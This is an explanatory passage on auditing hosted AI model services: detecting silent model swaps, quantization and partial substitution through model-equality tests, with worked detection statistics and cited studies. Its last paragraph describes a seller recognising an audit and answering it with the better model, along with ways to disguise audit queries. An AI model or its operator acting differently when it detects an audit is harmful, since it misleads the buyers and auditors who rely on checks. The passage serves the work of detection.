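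A seller who hosts the model can change it after the sale. She might switch to a cheaper model, or store the weights less precisely, which saves memory and computing time but can make answers worse. An update can also make answers worse without the seller intending it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI released three months apart. On questions about whether a number is prime, the March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. For a customer with that task, a trial in March would have been a poor guide to the model's accuracy in June.

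If the weights are public, an auditor can run the model independently and compare its answers with those of the hosted service. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin (2024) did this in *Model Equality Testing*. They sent the same prompts many times to a hosted service and to their own copy of the model, then measured the average similarity among the service's answers, among the copy's answers, and between the two groups. If both run the same model, the three averages should be about the same.

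Suppose the average similarity is 0.40 within the service's answers, 0.42 within the copy's answers and 0.30 between the two groups. The test statistic is 0.40 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.22. It would be close to zero for identical models. The auditor has to decide how far from zero it must be before chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the best version of the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across various alterations to the model. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's own weights. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag only one or two of 31 honest services. A detectable difference does not always mean the model is worse, though, and the test cannot show whether a company changed the model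 on purpose.

A buyer who has no copy of a closed model to compare with can save its trial questions and ask them again later. Suppose the trial model was right 90% of the time, and the seller now sends 30% of requests to a cheaper model that is right 80% of the time. Overall accuracy falls to 87%. If the buyer asks 100 questions and complains when fewer than 87 answers are right, it will catch the switch only about 43% of the time and will wrongly accuse an honest seller about 12% of the time. If it asks 1,000 questions and complains when fewer than 885 answers are right, it will catch the switch about 91% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest seller about 5% of the time.

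Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined this kind of partial substitution and found that tests based only on the text of the answers detect it poorly. Tests are stronger when they can use the probabilities behind each word, but many services do not provide these, and they would also help someone distill the model.

A seller could also recognise the audit and answer it with the good model. The audit is easy to recognise if the buyer sends the same 1,000 questions in one batch every month. The buyer would do better to write new questions of the same difficulty and mix them in with its ordinary requests.
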